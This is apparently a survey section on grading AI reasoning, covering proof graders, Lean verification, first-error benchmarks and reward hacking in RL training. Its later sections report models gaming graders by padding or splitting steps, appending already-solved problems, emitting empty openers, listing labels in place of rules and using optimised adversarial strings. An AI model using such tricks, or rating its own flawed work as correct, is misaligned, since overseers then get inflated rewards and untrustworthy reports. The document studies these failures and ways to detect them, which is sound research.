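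Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave every grader a reference solution and found that an open model graded about as well as Claude Opus 4.7. On 200 olympiad proofs, the open model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time and Claude did so 85.5% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Grading all 200 cost $0.32 with the open model and $32.45 with Claude. A grader that failed every proof would have scored 71.5%, so the models beat that baseline by only 16 and 14 points. Grayzel credits the reference solution for the open model's matching Claude, but Dekoninck and colleagues found that adding one raised or lowered most graders' accuracy by less than five points.

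On the full set of 1,000 proofs, Grayzel compared two ways to combine three cheap graders.

| Rule | Accepted proofs that are correct | Correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three pass it | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| All three pass it | 85.5% | 77.7% |

Even under the strict rule, the human grader had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. About a third of the proofs in this set were correct. If only a tenth had been correct, the same error rates would have made 44% of the accepted proofs wrong. However, 32 of the 45 wrongly accepted proofs were near misses, with human marks of 4 or 5 out of 7. The automated graders could not give those marks because their instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

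### Training a prover and its grader together

A proof grader can also supply the reward that an answer key supplies for short-answer problems. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the method that later open systems follow. They collected 17,503 olympiad-style problems, had a model write proofs, and paid experts to mark a sample of them as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They then trained a grader to write an analysis and a mark, with a reward of

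1 − |grader's mark − expert's mark|

This reward is an answer grade for the grader because it depends only on the mark, not on the analysis. A grader could earn full reward for failing a bad proof over an error it didn't contain. The DeepSeek team saw this risk and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors an analysis reported were real and justified the mark. They then multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's score, which added a step grade. The average quality of the analyses, as the meta-verifier judged it, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the marks stayed the same, so checking only the marks would have missed the improvement.

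The team then used the finished grader to train the prover. The prover had to write a proof and then assess it, with 76% of the reward based on the proof and 24% on an honest and accurate assessment. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, so the team labeled each new proof by running the grader on it many times and using the meta-verifier to confirm any reported errors. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels entirely replaced those from experts.

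The grader helped to train the prover, so its marks are poor evidence of the prover's ability, and Shao and colleagues had mathematicians check the contest results. With a large search, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human scored 90. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the official jury of the 2025 Putnam gave 86% to another DeepSeek model using the same search method, which would have placed it among the top three people. NVIDIA's IMO system used the same design but dropped the reward for self-assessment. The official marks are good evidence that training a prover against a model grader can produce valid proofs, though the prover may also learn to exploit the grader.

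### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Formal proof avoids most of the trouble with unreliable graders. In Lean, the most widely used language for it in AI research, a proof goes through five stages:

1. A person or a model translates the theorem into Lean, using definitions from its library or new ones.
2. The prover writes the proof, usually as a list of commands such as "use induction on n".
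3. Lean expands the commands into a complete object that spells out every inference.
4. The *kernel*, a small program at Lean's core, checks that every inference obeys the rules of the logic and that the last one gives the stated theorem.
5. The person checking the proof asks Lean which axioms it uses. This exposes any gap that the author left with the placeholder "sorry", as well as any extra assumption.

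If the kernel accepts the proof and the axioms are the usual ones, the theorem follows from the definitions. The prover can be a language model that guesses, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. Nobody has to estimate error rates or count votes. Readers still have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough that experts can inspect it and others can write independent versions.

Formal proofs have been harder for models to write. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a set of Putnam problems in ordinary language, while the best openly available Lean prover managed less than 19%. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 wrote Lean proofs for 17% of 41 statements from new research papers. Some of the statements could take thousands of lines to prove, and the test allowed a limited budget, so the figure is weak evidence of what a large effort can achieve.

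Lean can also help train graders of proofs written in natural language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label each step of 10,634 such proofs. Graders trained on these labels did better on four of five benchmarks than graders trained on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. Part of the gain may come simply from training on proofs, since the human labels cover short-answer problems.

### What the kernel leaves to people

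The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, and small conventions can change the meaning. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and the rule a − b + b = a fails because 2 − 3 + 3 = 3. Division by zero is allowed and gives zero. A translator who forgets these conventions can turn a true theorem into a false one or a hard problem into an easy one.

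A statement can also be empty, meaning that nothing satisfies its assumptions. Suppose a theorem is about infinite sequences of real numbers in which every term is smaller than the one before, and the translator writes "natural numbers" by mistake. No such sequence of natural numbers exists, so the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion about it, and that proof, though valid, shows nothing about the original theorem.

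*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and ordinary statements in more than half of a widely used set of olympiad-style problems in Lean. It also tested the whole process, in which a model reads a problem, translates it and proves the translation. Published success rates were 97% for translating and 69% for proving, which would give about 67% for both if the two were independent. The best result was about 36% when the proof had to match the original problem.

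The error can also be in the original problem rather than in its translation into Lean. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, found a Lean proof for problem 124 in a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out a key condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem, and that without it the answer follows from a known theorem. Aristotle had correctly proved this weaker version, but the question Erdős had meant to ask was still open.

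Several checks reduce the risk that a formal statement differs in meaning from the original. To find out whether the statement is vacuous, a formaliser can look for an example that satisfies all the theorem's conditions or try to derive a contradiction from them. They can also test a new definition by proving a few simple, well-known facts about it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a model translated the research statements and a human expert checked each translation. The MathArena team also used a program called Comparator, which stops a prover from using Lean's syntax to change the meaning of the statement it was given. Someone who understands the subject still needs to read the statement and its definitions, but this usually takes far less time than checking the whole proof.

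### Two results from 2026

How much of this checking a result needs depends on its form. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns polynomial maps from a space to itself. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the conjecture in three or more dimensions.

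To check a counterexample of this kind, a reader computes the determinant, confirms that it is constant, and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same point and so has no inverse. Any computer algebra program can do these calculations. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. The polynomials would refute the conjecture even if the model's reasoning had been full of errors, so grading the answer is enough here.

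Grading a proof that something exists can require expert judgment as well as a computer check. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. The computer check settles whether the formal theorem follows from its definitions, but experts have to judge whether those definitions capture what mathematicians and physicists mean by the theory. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof that month.

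The committee also found a fault that proof checkers don't test for. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026) state that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. This doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but readers who don't know how much came from earlier work will overestimate how much the AI contributed.

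### Is a proved theorem the right thing to grade?

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies harm mathematics when they treat famous problems as benchmarks. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say the real goal is understanding, and solving problems is only a proxy for it.

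Their objection applies to step grades as well as answer grades. A formal proof can be correct in every line and still leave its readers unable to say why the theorem is true or where else the idea might work. People who spend years on a problem usually develop methods and train students, so a solution used to be good evidence that understanding had grown. A solution that a machine supplies without that work is much weaker evidence.

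There are still good reasons to value the result. Mathematicians can build on a proved theorem before they fully understand its proof, and a counterexample lets them stop trying to prove something false. Understanding can also come later, and it is easier to look for an explanation once the result is known to be true. In his own article on the Jacobian counterexample, Tao tries to make sense of a result that a machine helped to find and explain it to other mathematicians. A benchmark that counts solved problems does not measure that work.

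## Tests of whether graders can find errors in reasoning

Step grades depend on the grader's accuracy. To test a grader, researchers collect reasoning traces, have people mark the first error in any flawed trace, and compare the grader's verdicts with those labels. They can score both *detection*, which is telling flawed traces from sound ones, and *localisation*, which is naming the step where the first error occurs. A grader can detect an error without locating it, for instance by solving the problem itself and comparing answers.

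A grader that rejects a flawed reasoning trace for the wrong reason may have reached the right verdict by luck. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most studies of AI oversight check only whether a judge's verdict is right. It argues that these results give less confidence in the judge's verdicts on new problems if nobody knows whether the judge found the real flaw.

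### The first-error test

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for later tests. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve open models generated for mathematics problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The grader has to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none.

In one example, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and changes 208° to −28°. The next step replaces −28° with 28°, which is valid in itself but relies on the earlier error. People could reasonably disagree about whether that step is correct, so graders on ProcessBench have to identify only the first error.

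If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the labelled step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it passes, the score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that passes everything has a = 0 and scores 0. One with a = 0.3 and b = 0.9 scores 0.45, well below the plain average of 0.6. Naming the step next to the labelled one counts the same as missing the error.

Three experts with doctoral-level training labelled each solution, and the team added a fourth and a fifth when they disagreed. Olympiad problems were hard enough that the experts hesitated over their labels, so the team showed them the reference solutions. Half the solutions in the sample had right answers. Of the solutions with right answers, the share with an error in the reasoning rose from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set.

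In 2024, the best grader was OpenAI's o1-mini, with an average F1 of 87.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. Process reward models (PRMs) did much worse. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which was trained on automatically generated labels, scored 31.5, far below the PRM trained on human labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low score for a PRM trained on automatically generated labels.

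### Logic and science

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to 3,595 solutions in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The table shows F1 scores for some of the best graders on both tests. The three language models could reason at length before giving a verdict.

| Grader | ProcessBench (mathematics) | LSR-Ben (logic and science) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
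| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM (8B) | 51.5 | 34.1 |

The best PRM, whose training labels all came from mathematics, comes within about six points of the best language model in mathematics but trails it by 27 points in other subjects. VersaPRM, which was also trained on other subjects, nearly matches that PRM outside mathematics with a ninth of the parameters. A PRM's mathematics score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would grade chemistry or law. None of the language models beats o1-mini's 2024 score on ProcessBench, possibly because the prompts differed or because of disagreement over the labels.

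PRMs and language models also fail differently. On flawed solutions, the Qwen PRM let the first error pass 57% of the time and flagged an earlier, sound step 17% of the time. GPT-5.5, without extended reasoning, let the first error pass 18% of the time but flagged an earlier step 42% of the time. Each correctly identified the step labelled as the first error in less than half of the flawed solutions. The four best PRMs were weakest on errors of knowledge, such as a false claim about biology, and missed 67% of them on average, compared with 29% for the four best language models.

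*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) extends the first-error test to long records of AI agents at work. The grader must find the step where the run first went wrong.

### Giving the grader the answer

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* examines how seeing a test set's reference answers affects a grader. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. Of the 237 traces, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. The errors were not planted. A step counted as an error if it asserted something false, but not if it only omitted a derivation.

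Eight language models graded every trace, first without the reference answer and then with it. The prompt that included the answer described it as known to be correct and warned that a solution can reach it and still contain a false step. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

| Average over eight graders | Without the answer | With the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces flagged | 0.619 | 0.836 |
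| Sound traces passed | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| First error located | 0.261 | 0.379 |

The graders score much higher when they are given the answer, but a program that ignored the reasoning would score higher still. If it flagged a trace whenever the final answer was wrong, it would catch 83 of the 107 flawed traces and pass all 130 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. It would miss the 24 flawed traces that reached the correct answer, and it would not locate any errors.

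The graders' gains follow the same pattern. When graders were given the answer, the share of traces they flagged rose by 30 percentage points among those with a wrong answer but fell by 8 points among those with flawed reasoning and a correct answer. Qwen3-32B, a small model that did little better than chance without the answer, flagged 96% of the wrong-answer traces with it, nearly as many as Claude Fable 5, the strongest grader in the study, which flagged 99%.

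The 8-point fall is uncertain because it rests on only 24 traces. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the answer may have made no difference or helped slightly. Most of the 24 errors were also minor. Eight were in work that the model repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that did not affect the result.

Only two traces reached the right answer without a valid argument. In one, the model had to count a system's eigenvalues below 14 and wrongly inferred that the non-zero ones come in equal pairs. The two relevant eigenvalues are about 11.79 and 11.85, which are unequal but both below 14, so the count was still right. Two cases are far too few to measure how well graders catch serious flaws behind right answers.

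### Swapping the answer

The same researchers then ran an experiment that did not depend on the 24 traces. They tested seven of the eight graders, keeping each trace the same and changing only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct.

For 82 traces with a wrong answer, the researchers told the graders that the wrong answer was correct. The share of traces flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the graders had the true answer and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a grader with no answer had located exactly where the first error occurred. The graders passed 2 of those cases when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

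The researchers paired 50 sound traces with wrong answers that another model had given to the same questions. The share of traces that the grader flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, the grader blamed an intermediate step instead of the conclusion, although the steps were sound and the same grader had passed them before. So even when a grader names a particular step, it can be reacting to the wrong answer.

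Stronger graders were no more reliable when given the false answer that matched the trace. Claude Fable 5 flagged 19% of the flawed traces, down from 83% when given no answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 27%, down from 84%.

A grader can reasonably use the answer when grading the steps. If the key is reliable, a trace whose answer matches it is more likely to be sound, by the reasoning behind the formula for P(sound | right). But the step grade is then partly an answer grade, and an evaluator who reports the two as independent counts some of the evidence twice. The step grade also adds least on traces with right answers, where people need it most.

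This influence could affect many step grades. The experts who labelled ProcessBench saw reference solutions, and Lightman and colleagues' labellers saw the right answer. Proof graders may be less affected, since a proof often has no final answer to match. Reference solutions also made little difference to most of the graders Dekoninck and colleagues tested.

Official answer keys can also contain false answers. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically defective. A grader that relies on such a key will tend to accept a trace that repeats its mistake and look for faults in one that avoids it. Withholding the answer removes this problem. An evaluator who prefers to supply it can run the swap on a sample of traces to measure how much the grader depends on it.

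### Right answers that the grader works out itself

A grader that can easily solve a problem can work out the answer itself, so withholding the answer is not enough to make it judge the reasoning alone. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 mathematics solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. The graders did not receive the answer, but each of the nine could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems.

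All nine models also gave full marks to at least 90% of the undamaged solutions. They were much worse at marking down the damaged ones: o1 did so 25% of the time, GPT-5 52%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79% and Claude Fable 5 83%. Every model caught at least 97% of the solutions that had a wrong answer as well as bad reasoning.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. The circular solution appeals to a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that the number must be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and, in its explanation, credited the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote.

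Some failures are less clear than this one. Another solution omits the subtraction 40 − 15 and states only the correct result, 25. The instructions required graders to penalise logical leaps, but many teachers would accept this one, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* would not count it as an error. The models' low scores therefore reflect both missed flaws and leniency about small ones. People were lenient too. In a test on grade-school problems, 195 American adults did little better than chance on missing steps. They caught 74.5% of damaged solutions overall, more than most of the models did, but also wrongly marked down 17% of the sound ones.

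To test whether the answer caused the leniency, Sun and colleagues added 1 to the final answer in damaged solutions that four open models had accepted. This reversed 50% to 87% of the verdicts, depending on the model. The models were right to reject the altered solutions, since the answers were now wrong, but the reasoning was just as bad in the versions they had accepted. The team got similar results when they left the text unchanged and altered only the model's internal representation of the answer during grading.

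PRMs showed the same weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 94% of the solutions with wrong answers, but only 68% of the damaged solutions with right answers. It rejected about half of the solutions with a missing step. One likely cause is training on rollout labels, which mark a bad step as correct if the solver later repairs it. Nobody had tuned these solutions to fool a PRM, but using a PRM's score as a training reward can produce solutions that do.

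### Right verdicts for poor reasons

A grader's work also has an outcome, its verdict, and a process, its reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose the better of two responses and explain the choice. Each pair came with a list of the specific reasons that human experts gave. *Rationale consistency* is the share of those reasons that also appear in the model's list, averaged over all pairs. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason.

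One pair consists of two advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second, mainly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second and gave three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini chose it too but gave none of those reasons. It praised the emojis and the label "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

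Across the test, the two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. A model can have a good reason that the experts did not list, and two experts might also list different reasons, so a score of 0.4 does not mean the model was wrong 60% of the time.

Training a grader only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for a right verdict by a score for the reasons, much as Shao and colleagues did for proof graders, consistency rose to 0.37. The larger model's average accuracy on two other tests of graders also rose, from 80.3% to 84.6%. Rewarding the reasons alone did not work, because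 the model's verdicts then stopped following from them.

When a model has only two responses to choose from, it often picks the right one by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often choose correctly while giving flawed critiques, whereas right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare among solutions to MATH problems. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had access to the reference solutions when it judged those solutions. Graders with that access tend to miss errors behind right answers, so the true rate of invalid reasoning may be higher.

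### How well people agree about the step

All of these tests use human labels as the ground truth. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, six annotators independently read 18 physics traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. In the main study, labels from physicists and labels from a debate between two language models agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of traces. Where both named a step, they named the same one in 51% of traces.

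The largest source of disagreement in the pilot was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an idea and then drops it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a mistaken step may also look plausible until a later step exposes it. One reader then marks the mistaken step and another marks the step that exposes it. People also don't always accept a step that a tool has flagged. Four annotators reviewed the reasoning failures flagged by the system in *ARBOR* (2026) and confirmed 110 of the 176 on which they reached a decision.

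Some studies report much higher agreement. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), annotators of puzzle solutions agreed about 91% of the time. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), which covers multi-step questions, two annotators agreed on at least 95% of each kind of yes-or-no judgement, but they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of the responses. Small disagreements can add up over a trace, so if two people agree on each step 95% of the time, and each step is independent of the others, they will agree on every step of a ten-step trace only about 60% of the time.

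This disagreement between annotators limits how well step-level accuracy can measure a grader's ability. If each annotator finds the true first error with probability p, and two annotators rarely make the same mistake, they will agree about p² of the time, so 43% agreement implies that p is about 0.66. A perfect grader would therefore match a single annotator's labels only about 66% of the time, and would be marked wrong on about a third of the traces. The pilot was small, so 66% is a rough estimate.

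Researchers can reduce the problem by settling disputes before they score the graders. When given the true answer, the eight physics graders located 38% of first errors, judged by the final labels. They located 63% on the 19 traces where the physicists, the models and the final label had all picked the same step, though those errors were probably also easier to find. Accepting a neighbouring step as correct helps less than it seems to, because it also makes graders more likely to be right by chance. After a correction for chance, the graders did no better under the looser rule.

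Another approach is to drop the disputed traces. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed, and the *LSR-Ben* team discarded about 15%. Their scores therefore measure how well graders do on traces where people can agree on the first error, and the same graders will probably do worse on ordinary traces.

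## How each kind of grade is gamed under training

Tests such as ProcessBench measure a grader on a fixed set of traces, but in reinforcement learning the traces keep changing. The model writes several solutions to a problem, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader wrongly rewards something the model can do, the model will do it more often, so a grading error that was rare at first can become common.

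Published error rates are weak evidence of how graders are gamed under training. Almost all of them come from fixed sets of outputs, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors. In one case the survey cites, a grader without a reference answer rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### Rewards for steps

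*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of open PRM. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the estimate after the last step is the solution's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, and a solution gets the score of its worst step.

The team first edited solutions from ProcessBench and recorded how the edits changed the 0-to-1 scores given by the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

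| Edit | Average change, Qwen PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach the solution to a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs rightly ignored changes of style. The Skywork PRM let most of the unfounded assumptions pass, while the Qwen PRM usually caught them. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalised solutions paired with the wrong question and that Qwen largely missed the mismatch, but this conflicts with the averages, which show a larger fall for Qwen. Either way, a solution to the wrong problem could still get a good score.

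Next, the team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smallest Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate, fluent solutions that were wrong. This kind of PRM predicts from the text so far whether a solution will succeed, and the model had learned to produce text that resembles successful solutions.

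Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the gain was style by rewording the trained model's solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, erasing 43% of the gain. The remaining 57% can hardly reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

In the first test, rewording barely affected the scores of ordinary solutions. That test used a larger Skywork PRM, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that style can have little effect on a PRM's scores for ordinary text even when the PRM rewards the unusual style that training produces.

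With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stopped. That sentence contains no error, so its worst step is flawless, and a grader that only looks for mistakes does not mark down a solution for attempting nothing.

Training under these conditions would be hard with any reward, because the small model could solve almost none of the problems and so produced few good solutions to reinforce. *Math-Shepherd* had reported higher accuracy on easier problems after training with a PRM's score as the reward. But such training can also fail on easier problems. Gupta and Joshi list a case in which it cut a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71% to 31%.

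Tiwari and colleagues also used an optimiser to find strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. One string of 100 tokens raised the smallest Skywork PRM's average score on eight unseen solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The larger Skywork PRM's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the Qwen PRM's fell. Yet the Qwen PRM was the one that gave full marks to an empty solution, so a PRM that withstands this kind of attack may still be a poor reward.

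### Padding, splitting and changing the subject

Many ways of gaming a step grade exploit how the step scores combine. If a grader averages them, adding m steps with an average score of u to a solution of k steps with an average of r changes the total by

m / (k + m) × (u − r)

Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for an average of 0.70. Adding four steps that restate earlier results and score 0.9 each raises the average to 0.80 without fixing the bad step, which now carries half the weight.

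*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin et al., 2026) measured how five PRMs respond to padding and to two other edits that leave the final answer unchanged. The study used 4,687 solutions, many of them deliberately corrupted. The table shows how often each edit raised the score by more than 10%.

| PRM | Restated steps added | Steps reordered | Confident phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
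| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Words such as "clearly" had little effect, but padding and reordering often raised scores. RLHFlow looks robust mainly because its scores were only weakly related to correctness, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for the others. The 10% threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.23 counts, and some of these gains are too small to matter much. Shihab and colleagues did not train a model against the PRMs, so the table shows weaknesses a model could exploit, but not how readily it would do so.

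In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) looked for more damaging edits, which make a correct solution wrong but still raise its score. A program tried many edits and kept the most effective one of each type and size. On grade-school problems, it found 44 edits that worked on the Qwen PRM when the step scores were averaged, and the largest gain was 0.294. It found only one when the lowest step score was used instead. The typical edit changed the answer to a nearby wrong number and added several steps that claimed to verify it, but the claims didn't matter, since plain filler also worked. On harder problems, 19 edits worked under the lowest-score rule, but none raised the score by more than about 0.02.

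Models learn similar tricks on their own. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used a PRM's grades to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The PRM was itself a language model that commented on each step and then judged the whole solution. The trained model learned to finish its answer and then append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while the trained model's test accuracy fell almost to zero. Tiwari and colleagues found the same weakness with their mismatched questions. A PRM may check whether the steps are sound without checking that they belong to the question.

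Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that mixed the verdict with the share of steps marked correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

The model responded by cutting simple operations into many small steps. If one step in four is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.75, but if the three correct steps are split into nine, it rises to 0.9. When a different formula divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, the model instead put its whole solution into a single step to earn full credit.

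The team stopped the appending by giving no reward to an output with more than one final answer, or with any text after the answer. With that rule and the PRM's verdict as the reward, the model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when trained on the answer key. So a grader that reads the steps can be a better reward than an answer key, at least over a training run of this length, if developers close the loopholes they notice.

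### Rewards for answers

A program that compares a final answer with a key is hard to fool. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers in mathematics accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time. Their usual mistake is to reject correct answers in an unexpected format, which they do in roughly one case in ten. This only gives a model a reason to format its answers properly. The model still has to reach the right answer, though the expert checks of solutions found that it can do so by a shortcut.

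Gaming starts when the check covers less than the task requires. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (April 2026), by Helff and colleagues, studies problems where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. The trained models often listed each example's label instead of inferring the rule, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. The checker accepted the lists because it tested only whether the examples had the right labels. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks, according to Gupta and Joshi, and from about step 250 of training the reward kept rising while true performance stalled.

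Helff and colleagues detect shortcuts by restating the problem in an equivalent form and checking whether the model's output still works. Suppose a puzzle shows five numbered shapes, and the hidden rule is to accept the red ones, which are 1, 3 and 4. The output "accept 1, 3 and 4" gets every label right. If the tester renumbers the shapes, that list fails, but "accept the red ones" still works. This exposes the shortcut without anyone reading the reasoning, so a more demanding answer grade can catch some failures that seem to call for a step grade.

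In programming, the usual answer grade is whether the code passes a set of tests, but wrong programs can pass weak tests. To measure how this affects training, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks, one with the original tests as the reward (about three per task) and the other with about a hundred generated tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two versions scored within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks. Two other small models gave similar results.

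Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong, so overly strict extra tests cannot account for all of the inflated reward. But the share of such programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the model had written the same wrong programs before training began. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes that the model was already making, without teaching it to look for weak tests. The training reward therefore overstated how good the model was, but training had hardly made the model worse. Larger models or longer training runs could give different results.

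When a language model judges the answers, the gaming can be much cruder. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. They also describe a training run in which the judge tended to approve phrases that sound like the start of reasoning. By the end of that run, 94% of the trained model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### Why some grader errors do little harm

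Other researchers have found that training tolerates a surprisingly bad grader. Suppose the grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, purely at random. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so being right is still worth

1 − a − b

more than being wrong. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. Learning slows down but goes in the same direction, until the errors are so frequent that the difference reaches zero.

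The experiments that Gupta and Joshi collect mostly fit this. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner and colleagues randomly reversed up to 15% of the verdicts, in whole groups of attempts, and the best result stayed within two points of training with a clean grader. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a MATH test with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. This tolerance has limits that the formula does not predict. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, and reversing the verdicts on just 10% of individual attempts, rather than on whole groups, lowered results by 3 to 5 points.

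Errors that depend on the text of the response are more dangerous, because a model can learn to trigger them. In arithmetic experiments in the survey, a model trained with a grader that wrongly accepted any response containing "python" reached an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. When the word triggered the error only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A PRM's errors also depend on the text, so the results on random noise offer little reassurance about step rewards.

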